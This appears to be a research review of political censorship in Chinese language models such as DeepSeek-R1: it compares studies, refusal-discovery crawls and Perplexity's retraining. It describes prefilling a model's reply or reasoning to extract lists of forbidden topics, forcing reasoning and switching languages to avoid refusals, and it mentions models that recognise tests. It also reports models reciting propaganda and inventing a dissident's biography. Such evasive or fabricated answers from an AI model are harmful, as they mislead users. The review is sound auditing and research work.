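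These results make sense if R1 learned to skip its reasoning and recite a stock reply as a single habit. Making it start reasoning would break the habit, while removing its reasoning on a question about tea would rarely trigger it. Another experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that a model can learn such a habit from very few examples. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The resulting model withheld 191 of 200 answers to new questions about Taiwan. It also answered some unrelated science questions without reasoning first. The same effect could explain why DeepSeek-R1-70B often skipped its reasoning on harmless questions, but DeepSeek has not published the training examples that would confirm this.

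### Why the studies disagree

Qiu and colleagues found far less outright censorship than Naseh and colleagues did, and suggested that this was because the earlier study had tested distilled models with stricter moderation. This is a mistake, because Naseh and colleagues built their collection with the full R1. They also tested six distilled models, none of which withheld more than 0.30% of the answers.

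The audit used Mandarin and the larger collection was in English, but that difference can't explain why R1 reasoned so often in the audit. When Naseh and colleagues had their questions translated into Chinese, R1 still censored 99.57% of them, almost always with a stock statement and no reasoning.

Question selection explains part of the difference. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 had censored, while Qiu and colleagues used every topic on their list, including mild ones. But both studies drew their topics from the China Digital Times archive. Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of their 96 categories, without first checking how R1 would respond, and R1 censored more than 90% of the questions in 86 of the categories. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain why 634 of 646 topics produced a trace.

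The wording of the prompt probably matters too. Answering a question about who ordered a crackdown requires a particular fact, but R1 can comment on a social issue at length and in general terms without saying anything forbidden. It may therefore have been less likely to give a stock reply when invited to comment.

The host could have had an even larger effect. In *Update README.md*, a change to the instructions published with the model, DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes skips its reasoning on "certain queries" and that this can harm performance. The update doesn't mention politics. DeepSeek recommends that anyone running the model make every reply begin with reasoning. If DeepSeek's own API did this in early 2025, Qiu and colleagues would have received traces on topics where a downloaded copy might have produced none. Their 72 cases would then resemble the 202 in which R1 reasoned at length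 and still withheld the answer.

This would also help explain conflicting findings about DeepSeek-R1-70B. Rager and colleagues found that it refused many topics sensitive to the Communist Party, usually with an empty trace. Naseh and colleagues put 10,030 questions to what appears to be the same model and found no refusals or stock statements with an empty trace. In 0.15% of cases, it wrote some reasoning and then withheld the answer. One team may have enforced reasoning while the other did not, though their questions also differed.

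None of the papers tests this explanation. Testing it would require asking the same weights each question several times, both with and without enforced reasoning. Repetition matters because refusals can vary from run to run, as Ablove and colleagues found. Qiu and colleagues report only one reply per topic. They also report setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 1.3, but according to DeepSeek's documentation from February 2025, the temperature setting had no effect on its reasoning model.

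The results may not carry over to newer models. According to DeepSeek's instructions for R1-0528, a later version of R1, operators no longer need to force the model to reason. DeepSeek's current *Thinking Mode* documentation shows that the API still returns V4 Pro's reasoning trace separately from its answer, so researchers could repeat the audit on that model.

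## Asking DeepSeek-R1 the same thing in other languages and tasks

Another way to seek a withheld answer is to change the question. If DeepSeek-R1 learned its stock replies from a particular kind of question, the same request in a less familiar form may not trigger them. Naseh and colleagues translated thousands of censored questions into Chinese, Korean and Farsi. They also asked R1 to summarise or translate texts on censored subjects.

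### The 10,030 questions

An existing collection contained many harmful prompts, and o3-mini-high had also declined about 83% of the collection, so the researchers built their own. A lower refusal rate in Farsi on the existing prompts might only have shown that R1's ordinary safety training was weaker in that language.

They drew their 96 categories from 1,965 deleted articles. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about the categories, with 10 for each person, 14 for each historical event and 20 for each remaining category. For people and events, it mixed fixed templates with more specific questions.

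Most of the final questions came from ordinary internet users. The researchers searched two public collections of about 85 million posts each, one from Reddit and one from Twitter. They kept posts of moderate length that contained a sensitive keyword, then used GPT-4o to pick out the clearly written English questions about China.

The safety check, which used o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the trial on R1 left 10,030 questions. Of these, 45.1% came from Reddit, 44.6% from Twitter and 10.3% from GPT-4o.

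The questions from GPT-4o give a rough idea of how often R1 censors such questions. About 1,033 of the 1,164 were kept, so R1 must have censored at least 89% of those it received. The paper doesn't say how many Reddit and Twitter questions reached R1, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

R1 was just as strict with the new questions that GPT-4.1 wrote, censoring all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories. The lowest rates the researchers mention are 76.67% for the Dalai Lama, 73.33% each for smog and Lei Yang, who died in police custody, and 66.67% for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous economic campaign. If no category fell below 66.67%, R1 censored between 95% and 98% of the 2,880 new questions.

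### Chinese, Korean and Farsi

GPT-4o translated all 10,030 questions, R1 answered them, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies, counting one as censored if R1 refused or recited a slogan-like paragraph that didn't answer the question. R1 censored 99.57% of the questions in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Outright refusals almost disappeared in all three languages, so nearly every censored reply was a slogan-like paragraph.

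The English rate is 100% only because the researchers discarded every question that R1 answered in English. If R1 gives a stock reply to a question 8 times in 10, that question will probably enter the collection and count as censored in English. But R1 would still answer it one time in five if asked again in English. Some fall in the other languages is therefore expected even if language has no influence. Asking the English questions a second time would have measured how much of the fall to expect from repetition alone, but the researchers don't report doing so.

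The effect is probably small. The Chinese questions also went through R1 a second time, and it censored all but about 43 of them. R1 may be stricter in Chinese than in English, which would hide some of the expected fall, but its high censorship rate on new English questions also suggests that its behaviour is fairly consistent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 19 percentage points in Korean, let alone 39 in Farsi.

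Naseh and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect how much attention each language received when DeepSeek trained R1 to censor its answers. This is plausible, since a Chinese developer has the most reason to test its model in Chinese and English. Poor translation could also contribute, because many of the questions began as social media posts, and a mistranslated name or slang term might hide what a question is about. R1 may also understand Farsi less well.

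It is also unclear how many of the 3,900 Farsi replies were accurate and complete, because GPT-4.1 counted partial answers and factual errors as uncensored. Translating a question adds no facts to it, so if R1 gives the right name or date in Farsi after reciting a slogan in English, it almost certainly learned the fact in training. Nobody has checked the Farsi replies for such cases.

### Summaries and translations

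R1 behaved very differently when the researchers supplied the sensitive material. They had GPT-4o translate the 1,965 deleted articles into English and added 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive categories. In separate experiments, they asked R1 to summarise and to translate these texts, and saw no evidence of censorship in either task.

They concluded that direct questions are more likely to trigger R1's censorship than tasks of this kind. This would make sense if DeepSeek's censorship training used mostly sensitive questions paired with approved replies, because a request with a long article attached is not much like those examples.

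However, the experiment doesn't recover anything that R1 was withholding. If a Wikipedia page gives an estimated death toll for June 1989 and R1's summary repeats it, the number came from the page, and R1 could have written the same summary without learning anything about 1989 in training. The experiment shows that R1 will repeat sensitive facts. It would show that R1 can recall them only if R1 added a correct detail that wasn't in the text. A task that supplies a subject but no facts, such as Qiu and colleagues' request for comments, is a better test of recall.

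The summaries may also have been less complete than they seemed. Naseh and colleagues give no scores for the two tasks and don't explain how they looked for omissions. A summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing death toll is easy to overlook among 2,020 texts. Omissions are easier to find in a translation, where every sentence of the source should have a counterpart.

Inducing R1 to reason before answering worked better than any change of language, recovering output, accurate or not, for 97.86% of the English questions.

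### Changes of wording

The collection can't show how much wording matters, because the researchers didn't ask the same question in several ways. Refusals made up 7.8% of R1's censored replies to questions from GPT-4o, compared with 3.3% for Reddit and 1.0% for Twitter. GPT-4o's questions were shorter and covered a different mix of subjects, so either difference could explain the higher share.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tests tone more directly, with questions on eight sensitive Chinese topics in four tones: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. Each question had a counterpart about another country. Questions about Tiananmen, for example, were paired with questions about Kent State University, where American troops shot students in 1970. For 29 of the 32 questions, at least one Chinese model censored the version about China but not its counterpart. The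 exceptions were the neutral and pointed questions about Covid and the neutral question about censorship.

A polite, neutral question therefore doesn't reliably avoid censorship. But Frank pooled the results of about 20 models and counted a question as censored if even one answer was, so the result doesn't show whether a particular model answers more openly when the tone is mild. Frank's early comparison of only eight questions also suggested widespread political discrimination, but most of it disappeared with 32 questions, so anecdotes about a clever rewording deserve similar caution.

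Early press reports said that DeepSeek's chatbot would answer if users altered the spelling of sensitive words. These reports may well be true, but they describe individual conversations, without counts or repeated attempts. The misspellings could have evaded a keyword filter on the hosted service, or they could have failed to trigger a refusal that the model learned in training. A few screenshots aren't enough to tell which happened or to rule out chance.

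Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, had less success with rewording. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, its staff tested the hosted chatbots of DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba. They got almost identical replies however they phrased questions about human rights or China's political system. They asked DeepSeek twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison. Both answers praised China's judiciary as independent, and neither mentioned her name.

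### Refusals in Chinese and English

Naseh and colleagues found little difference between Chinese and English, but they compared the languages only on R1. Pan and Xu (2026) compared nine models, four of them Chinese, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They wrote 145 questions based on Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

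When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu reason that if the Chinese text in the training data were the main cause of the refusals, switching to English should have reduced them more.

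Pan and Xu also compared the models on 30 questions they considered less sensitive, such as ones about government institutions and regulations. Chinese and non-Chinese models differed much less on these. This suggests that the Chinese models' refusals depend on the subject and don't come from a general lack of ability. Pan and Xu acknowledge that this doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals.

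Pan and Xu's measure of refusal has a large gap. They translated English replies into Chinese, then searched replies of up to 100 Chinese characters for words such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This would miss most of R1's long patriotic statements, and also a Chinese model's claim that the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist. They measured such errors separately, but only for answers in Chinese, and found DeepSeek completely inaccurate about 22% of the time. A model that refused in Chinese and recited an official statement in English would therefore look more open in English than it was.

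Some questions also differed in wording between English and Chinese. In Pan and Xu's full list, one question refers to the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English and the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese. Another uses "Taiwan" in English and "Republic of China" in Chinese. The English version of a third uses "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post pro-government comments, while the Chinese version uses the neutral term "internet commentators". These differences could account for some of the measured language effect.

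Pan and Xu began nearly every question with "Please tell me about" and didn't set out to study wording. They note that calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist might change the reply.

### Official statements in Chinese and English

The language effect can be much larger when researchers count official statements instead of refusals. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. The subjects ranged from food to human rights. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it brought in China or the Party's views without good reason. A score of 2 meant this material displaced a substantial part of the answer.

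In one reply about Australia's view of the international order, Kimi soon turned to the Communist Party's leadership and China's commitment to peace. On the ten most sensitive topics, answers scored 2 or 3 in 24% of cases in English and 59% in Mandarin. Nearly all of the change came from three of the four models:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
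| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

In this test, DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes gave the official line when the question didn't mention China. On political topics, the subject of the question mattered more than the country. A question about Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately, could prompt a statement on sovereignty even if it was about food.

The exact percentages are less certain because CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and relied on automatic translation and an AI judge. Frank found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. This alone wouldn't create a difference between languages, but a judge might recognise Party slogans more easily in Chinese. The models also ran through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies that can add their own instructions. OpenRouter may have used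 different companies for the Mandarin test, which took place almost four weeks later. Still, GLM-5's increase from 8% to 62% is too large to dismiss easily.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in another Kimi model. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) measured how many of the Party's talking points appeared in the model's answers. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. Neither this score nor CEIAS's measures how many correct facts a model left out.

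How models withhold answers can also change with the language. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* and found a shift from refusal towards deflection when the questions were in Chinese. Someone counting only refusals could mistake this shift for openness.

### Why some tests find no benefit from switching

Reporters Without Borders reached the opposite conclusion about language. Its staff tried more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found that questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same results as questions in Mandarin. They gave no counts by language, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

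They also used hosted chatbots, where filters can hide a difference between languages. In Li's test, for example, DeepSeek's chatbot revealed much more in English than in Chinese, but the service then deleted several of the English answers. Naseh and colleagues studied R1's weights without such a filter, so their Farsi result may not apply to DeepSeek's own website.

The effect of language also depends on the model. CEIAS found no language effect in Qwen 3.5, which makes the similar results that Reporters Without Borders got from Alibaba's chatbot less surprising. R1 censored nearly everything in both Chinese and English, so its results in the two languages could differ only slightly.

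*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) even found one DeepSeek model doing worse in English than in Chinese. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in both languages. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so the test measures agreement with a political position as well as knowledge. R1 passed none in either language. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, which Ko suggests may be the result of deliberate propaganda training for foreign audiences.

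The evidence for this is very weak. Only four answers changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. Ko calculates a p-value of 0.046 using an approximation that is unreliable for so few cases. An exact version of the same test gives 0.125, which is not statistically significant. Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 also did worse in English, but by only one question each, and MiniMax M2 did better by one. The Chinese questions used the traditional characters common in Taiwan, which might have made answers favourable to Taiwan more likely.

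A model's answers can differ between languages even without censorship training. Fortune (2026) describes a comparison in which Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8% of the time. As with Mistral Medium's denials about Xinjiang, the likely cause is the Chinese text that the model learned from. Some of the gap in Kimi or GLM probably has the same cause. Researchers could estimate how much by asking Chinese and non-Chinese models the same questions and comparing their language gaps, as long as they count official statements and false answers as well as refusals.

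## Questioning a model in stages to list the topics it refuses

Most of the studies described so far began with a list of subjects that someone expected a Chinese model to avoid, such as the deleted articles in the China Digital Times archive. Such a test can't find a restriction that nobody thought to look for. Rager and colleagues tried to find every topic a model refuses, without a starting list or access to the developer's training data. They call this harder problem refusal discovery.

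The Iterated Prefill Crawler is a program that gets a model to suggest topics, then checks whether the model refuses them. It is named after the web crawlers that search engines use, which follow links from one page to the next. The program similarly uses each refused topic to find related ones.

### How the crawler works

A crawl starts from a single generic phrase about sensitive topics. In each round, the program picks a term at random from those it has collected and asks the model about it. It also prefills the model's reply, writing an opening that leads into a list of topics to avoid. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so it tends to write the list even if it would have refused a plain request for one. With a reasoning model, the program prefills the reasoning trace instead. It keeps only the first ten terms of each list because longer lists tend to become repetitive.

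The program then removes duplicates. It translates Chinese terms into English, tidies the text and turns each term into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a term's embedding is too similar to that of an earlier term, the program drops the new term. The researchers chose the similarity cut-off using 154 pairs of terms they had labelled by hand. No cut-off worked well in every case, so another language model groups the remaining terms into topics after the crawl.

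To test a new term, the program has the model write six requests for help with it, then gives the model those requests as ordinary questions. A term counts as refused if the model declines to write or carry out at least three of the six. The program adds refused terms to the pool from which later rounds start.

The test has to be separate from the first stage because the prefilled opening words imply that forbidden topics exist, and a model may complete the list even if its training included no such rules. It could take terms from web pages about other chatbots or from the published rules of Chinese websites. A term is therefore only a guess until the model refuses ordinary requests about it.

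The test also makes mistakes. The terms that Rager and colleagues published for DeepSeek-R1-70B include Xi Jinping, the Chinese government's policies and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but also an unfinished phrase and a stock apology. The test should have rejected the last two. Perhaps the model was asked to write a request about an apology and produced another apology, which then counted as a refusal.

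With only six requests per term, the result also depends heavily on chance. If a model refuses half of all requests about a term, and each request is independent, the test will class the term as refused about two times in three. If the model refuses one request in five, the test will still class the term as refused about 10% of the time. A crawl that tests hundreds of terms will therefore class some as refused that the model usually answers.

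Finally, the model ranks the topics by sensitivity. It compares two at a time and picks the more sensitive one. The program turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Rankings based on different random pairs agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model's choices are therefore consistent, but it might still answer questions about a topic it ranks as highly sensitive.

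### The check on Tulu-3

To find out how much a crawl misses, the researchers used Tulu-3-8B, a small open-weight model built on Meta's Llama, because its refusal training is public. Its safety training data covers 36 topics, many of them unrelated to danger. Eleven involve treating the model as a person, for example by asking about its preferences, and others involve incomplete questions or requests for things a text model can't produce.

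With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 83% of the 36 topics. For comparison, the researchers simply asked the model about its rules and the subjects it avoids, and this found 77%. The paper's abstract gives the crawler's count as 31 topics, but the table of results adds up to 30. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because 30 out of 36 is 83% and the paper lists six topics that the crawler missed.

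Asking outright found 28 topics, and the crawler found only two more, subjective questions and requests for unsupported kinds of output. Both methods found all 16 topics related to harm, privacy and misinformation, but asking outright needed fewer prompts. On this evidence, the crawler is hardly worth the extra effort.

The check improved the refusal test. At first, the researchers put each term into the same simple question. This worked for subjects like fraud but missed refusals that depend on what the user wants. For example, Tulu-3 refuses requests about "personal preferences" only when someone asks it to state its own. The researchers solved this problem by having the model write the requests.

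The score measures only how many known topics the crawler found, so it doesn't penalise false discoveries. None of the 36 topics is a political restriction of the kind found in Chinese models, so the check also doesn't measure how well the crawler finds such restrictions.

### Political refusals in DeepSeek-R1-70B

The crawler was much more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a distilled model built on Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers asked the model directly what it refused to discuss, they found safety topics such as weapons, fraud and privacy violations, but missed the politically sensitive ones. The crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, protests, sensitive historical events, Covid-19 and censorship itself. Llama-3.3-70B generally answered questions on these subjects, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training.

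Rager and colleagues don't establish why asking directly worked for one model and not the other. One possible reason is that models learn from a lot of text about AI safety rules. A model could therefore produce a typical list of such rules without any information about its own training. That list would match much of Tulu-3's training data, but it would not include a restriction specific to one developer. DeepSeek may also have trained its models not to discuss their political restrictions.

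The way the program starts the reply also affects which topics it finds. The researchers compared five methods on a related model, and the best one found 16 of 17 groups of topics. It missed Chinese historical events, which some of the other methods found, so even a long crawl can overlook an important subject.

### Why another study found almost no refusals

When Naseh and colleagues tested the 70B model, it withheld only 0.15% of its answers, or about 15. Most of the answers that DeepSeek's distilled models withheld concerned Tiananmen. These results are hard to reconcile with a model that refuses requests about Taiwan, human rights and Covid-19.

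The two teams almost certainly tested the same weights, because DeepSeek released only one 70B model distilled from R1, but they may have run the model at different precision. Rager and colleagues describe the copy behind their published list as quantised (stored with fewer bits) in one place and as a 16-bit version in another. A difference in precision could have affected their results, because quantisation brought back refusals in R1 1776, a DeepSeek model that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove them.

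A more likely explanation is the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, tested three of the smaller distilled models that Naseh and colleagues also tested. Their template opened the reasoning trace but left the model free to close it immediately. On 1,455 sensitive prompts, these models refused far more often than Naseh and colleagues found:

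| Distilled model | Refused, Cyberey and Evans | Skipped reasoning, Cyberey and Evans | Withheld, Naseh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 25.0% | 59.8% | 0.26% |
| Qwen-7B | 32.4% | 75.3% | 0.29% |
| Qwen-32B | 43.6% | 74.8% | 0.30% |

Nearly all of the refusals came without any reasoning. If Naseh and colleagues used a template that made the models reason, most of these refusals could have disappeared. They don't name their template, but the one reply they print from a distilled model has a marker at the end of the reasoning and none at the start, which would fit a template that supplied the opening marker. In Rager and colleagues' sample, by contrast, almost every refusal had an empty trace, so their template must have allowed the model to skip its reasoning.

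The prompts also differed. Cyberey and Evans took most of theirs from what appears to be the public collection that Naseh and colleagues rejected for its many harmful requests, so some of the refusals in the table are ordinary safety refusals. But harmful content alone can't explain why the models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75% of the sensitive prompts. When Cyberey and Evans gave them 513 plainly harmful prompts, the models skipped it at most 5.1% of the time.

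Two people could easily end up with different templates for the same model. The Hugging Face user erichartford asked the company Neural Magic, in *Update tokenizer_config.json*, to correct its copy of the 70B model because the model often skipped its reasoning. DeepSeek had changed its official template in February 2025 so that replies would begin with reasoning, but Neural Magic had copied the older one.

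Language probably contributed too. Naseh and colleagues questioned the distilled models in English. Rager and colleagues published roughly 50 terms for the 70B model, and all but three are in Chinese. The crawler writes its test requests in Chinese whenever a term contains Chinese characters. The list for Llama-3.3-70B is also mostly Chinese, so the prevalence of Chinese terms may have more to do with the crawler than with DeepSeek, because a Chinese term in the pool tends to lead to others.

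Frank found that six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

The teams may disagree partly because they counted different things. The crawler searches for refusals, so the number of topics it finds is a poor measure of how often a model refuses in general. It also requests help, which might mean drafting criticism of China's leaders, whereas Naseh and colleagues asked questions. A model might explain a protest but decline to write a slogan for it.

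The template seems the most important of these factors because refusals in all three smaller models depended heavily on skipped reasoning, though this is an inference from other models. To test it, researchers could give the 70B model the same questions in English and Chinese, with and without enforced reasoning. If the template is the main cause, refusals should become common in English when the model can skip its reasoning. If language matters more, they should stay rare in English and appear mostly in Chinese.

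### What a crawl can't find

The crawler detects refusals, so it misses a model that answers with an official statement or a falsehood. This is a serious weakness when testing Chinese models. The full R1 mostly recites stock statements, so a crawl could make it look willing to discuss most sensitive topics.

The distilled models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Cyberey and Evans's test, 33% to 44% of replies to sensitive prompts skipped the reasoning but contained no refusal phrase, and many of these repeated the government's position. In Frank's human review of answers in Chinese, Qwen used propaganda framing in 94% and DeepSeek in 78%. About a third of DeepSeek's answers also contained factual errors.

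A crawler could use a broader test. *Refusal Steering* (2025) uses a language model to judge each answer against twelve categories of refusal, because newer Chinese models often change the subject, omit information or repeat state narratives. Such a judge would catch more evasions, but it would also make mistakes and might miss a fluent false statement if it had no reference answer.

The crawler also works only if the model can name the topic. A model might refuse every question about a particular strike without ever listing labour disputes as sensitive. The researcher must also be able to write the opening words of the model's reply. This is always possible with downloaded weights, but Rager and colleagues found that most popular hosted services did not allow it. Anthropic's service did, and the team used it to crawl Claude 3.5 Haiku.

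Even a correct list of refused topics doesn't show which ones the developer meant to restrict. When Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to withhold answers about Taiwan, it also began withholding answers about other sensitive Chinese topics. A crawler would list those topics too, although nobody had trained the model to avoid them.

Official statements can spread in a similar way. CEIAS found that Kimi switched to the Communist Party's messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics in other countries, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The companies seem unlikely to have written a separate rule for each country. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that separating intended restrictions from accidental ones would require the training data.

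### Automated audits with longer conversations

The crawler tests each request on its own, but some withholding may appear only after several exchanges. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, automates longer conversations. A researcher briefly describes a situation, and one language model, the auditor, acts it out with the model under test. The auditor can simulate tools and return to an earlier point to try a different approach. Another model then scores the transcript.

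Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 of these situations. Two auditors ran each one on every model, producing 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored every transcript. The scores cover behaviour such as deceiving users and cooperating with misuse. The announcement does not discuss withholding political information.

No published study from 2026 seems to have used Petri to map withheld political answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which studies censored Chinese models, mentions Petri and a similar tool, Bloom, only as related work on auditing. *AuditBench* (2026) uses Petri, but on models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours. It ran 106 standard situations three times each, with up to 15 turns per conversation, and kept the 50 transcripts that a judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. This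 selection might exclude a calm official statement about Xinjiang.

Petri could be adapted for this purpose. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, which Meridian Labs develops with the UK AI Security Institute, lets researchers write their own scenarios. For instance, they could have a student ask for help with an essay on 1989 and give the judge a list of facts that a good answer should contain. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation, which would let it change one question and keep the rest the same.

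In a longer conversation, the auditor may mention the missing fact, and the model may simply repeat it. Earlier answers also stay in the context and can influence later ones. The crawler's separate test was meant to solve this problem, and any topic or fact that emerges in a longer conversation would also need another test in a new one, without the auditor's hints.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic rewrote its test situations and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages, which together cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Nobody has measured whether recognising a test makes a Chinese model more or less open about politics.

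The service that runs a model can also block its answers. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave ordinary but politically sensitive tasks to an agent that used Kimi K2.5 through its provider's API. When the tasks involved subjects such as news about Jimmy Lai, the jailed Hong Kong publisher, the API repeatedly cut off the reply with an "unknown error". A web search can bring up such a subject even when the user didn't mention it. An auditor might mistake these errors for refusals by the model, so researchers studying what training put into the weights should run the model on their own computers.

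## Retraining models so that they stop withholding

Rewording a question helps one user without changing the model. Because DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, a company can also train the model further and publish a version that answers these questions for everyone. Perplexity, an American AI search company, did this within a month of R1's release. Other companies have since published modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and several report that the censorship almost disappears. However, most of the evidence comes from the companies' own tests, and a model that has stopped refusing can still give a wrong or incomplete answer.

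### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity's version is called R1 1776. Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776* lists its release date as 18 February 2025 and its size as 671 billion parameters, the same as the original. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to detect these topics in several languages and used it to find 40,000 sensitive prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the prompts came from users and that Perplexity also gathered factual responses. The company then trained R1 on pairs of questions and answers.

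Developers retrain a model to stop withholding with much the same method they use to teach it to refuse, and both kinds of training can leave earlier learning in place. DeepSeek's training left R1's facts intact, and Perplexity's retraining may have made factual answers more likely without erasing the model's tendency to recite official positions.

The method also makes it harder to tell what R1 had learned, because R1 1776 could have learned new facts from Perplexity's answers. A correct answer from R1 1776 is therefore weaker evidence that R1 was withholding something than a correct answer from R1 itself.

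Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes two kinds of test. For the first, the company compiled more than 1,000 examples in several languages, and human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade the question or give an "overly sanitized" response. The second tested mathematics and reasoning, where R1 1776 performed about as well as R1. Perplexity also describes the model's information as accurate and factual, but neither kind of test measures whether its answers on subjects such as Chinese history are correct.

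### How the refusals came back

Perplexity also fine-tuned the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-70B. Rager and colleagues ran their crawler on two versions of the fine-tuned model, one with 16 bits for each weight and one with 8. The 8-bit version refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, Covid-19 and censorship, while the 16-bit version refused none of them.

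When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the pro-democracy demonstrations. The 8-bit copy left its reasoning trace empty and gave a stock refusal, as DeepSeek's own models do. Both the refusal and the skipped reasoning had returned, so the retraining had probably suppressed this behavior without removing it. The 8-bit copy was still somewhat more open than DeepSeek-R1-70B, because it answered requests about protests and subversive content.

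This affected Perplexity's customers too. Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in the company's API, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running the quantised version, while the company had evaluated the unquantised one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Rager and colleagues don't say whether it returned to 16 bits or retrained the model.

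Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, and half that at 8 bits. The full R1 1776 needs about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Its Hugging Face page lists 12 quantised versions, so others besides Perplexity also have a reason to shrink it.

The saving comes from rounding. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the software replaces each weight with the nearest value available. Suppose the available values in one part of the model are 0.01 apart, and retraining moved a weight from 0.4212 to 0.4234. Both numbers round to 0.42, so quantisation erases the change. If retraining moved another weight from 0.4240 to 0.4262, the two numbers round to 0.42 and 0.43, so quantisation makes the change more than four times as large. Across billions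 of weights, such errors partly cancel out. Quantisation therefore adds a small error to the retrained model rather than simply restoring the old one.

A small error can matter a lot when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. At the start of a reply, a model like this one can either begin to reason or close the trace at once. The ratio of the two probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between the model's scores for the two options. If the score for reasoning is 0.5 higher and there are no other options, the model will reason 62% of the time. If rounding errors shift the difference by 1, so that the score for reasoning is 0.5 lower, it will reason only 38% of the time. With software that always picks the most likely token, the model would go from always reasoning to never reasoning. This choice can decide the whole answer to a sensitive question, because an empty trace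 usually leads to the stock reply.

This would explain the result, but it is a hypothesis. Rager and colleagues offer no mechanism of their own. They cite a paper on a deliberate attack in which someone prepares a model to misbehave only after quantisation, but nothing suggests that Perplexity or DeepSeek did this. A difference in chat templates could also produce empty traces in only one copy. To rule that out, a researcher could give both copies exactly the same input and compare the probabilities of the first token.

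Rager and colleagues present the refusals as something their crawler found and Perplexity's fixed set of questions missed, but Perplexity had tested a different copy of the model. Its questions covered the same kinds of subjects, so they would probably have revealed the refusals if Perplexity had also tested the version it was selling.

### Whether the retrained model was more accurate

Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776 with the original R1 on 600 prompts, using their own method to elicit answers from the original without changing its weights. Two language models judged each pair of answers. One preferred the original R1's answer for 58.17% of the prompts, and the other preferred it for 62.5%.

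Chance is unlikely to explain margins this large, but they are still modest, because the original's answer failed to win about four times in ten. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since they were testing their own method. And a judge's preference doesn't measure accuracy. Language models tend to favour long, fluent answers, and a judge with little information about a Chinese dissident may miss a mistake in either answer.

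Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 about Qin Yongmin, a democracy activist whom a Chinese court sentenced to 13 years in prison for subversion in 2018. The model invented a biography. Perplexity's test for evasion would count such an answer as a success, but it is worse for the reader than a refusal, which at least makes it obvious that they have to look elsewhere.

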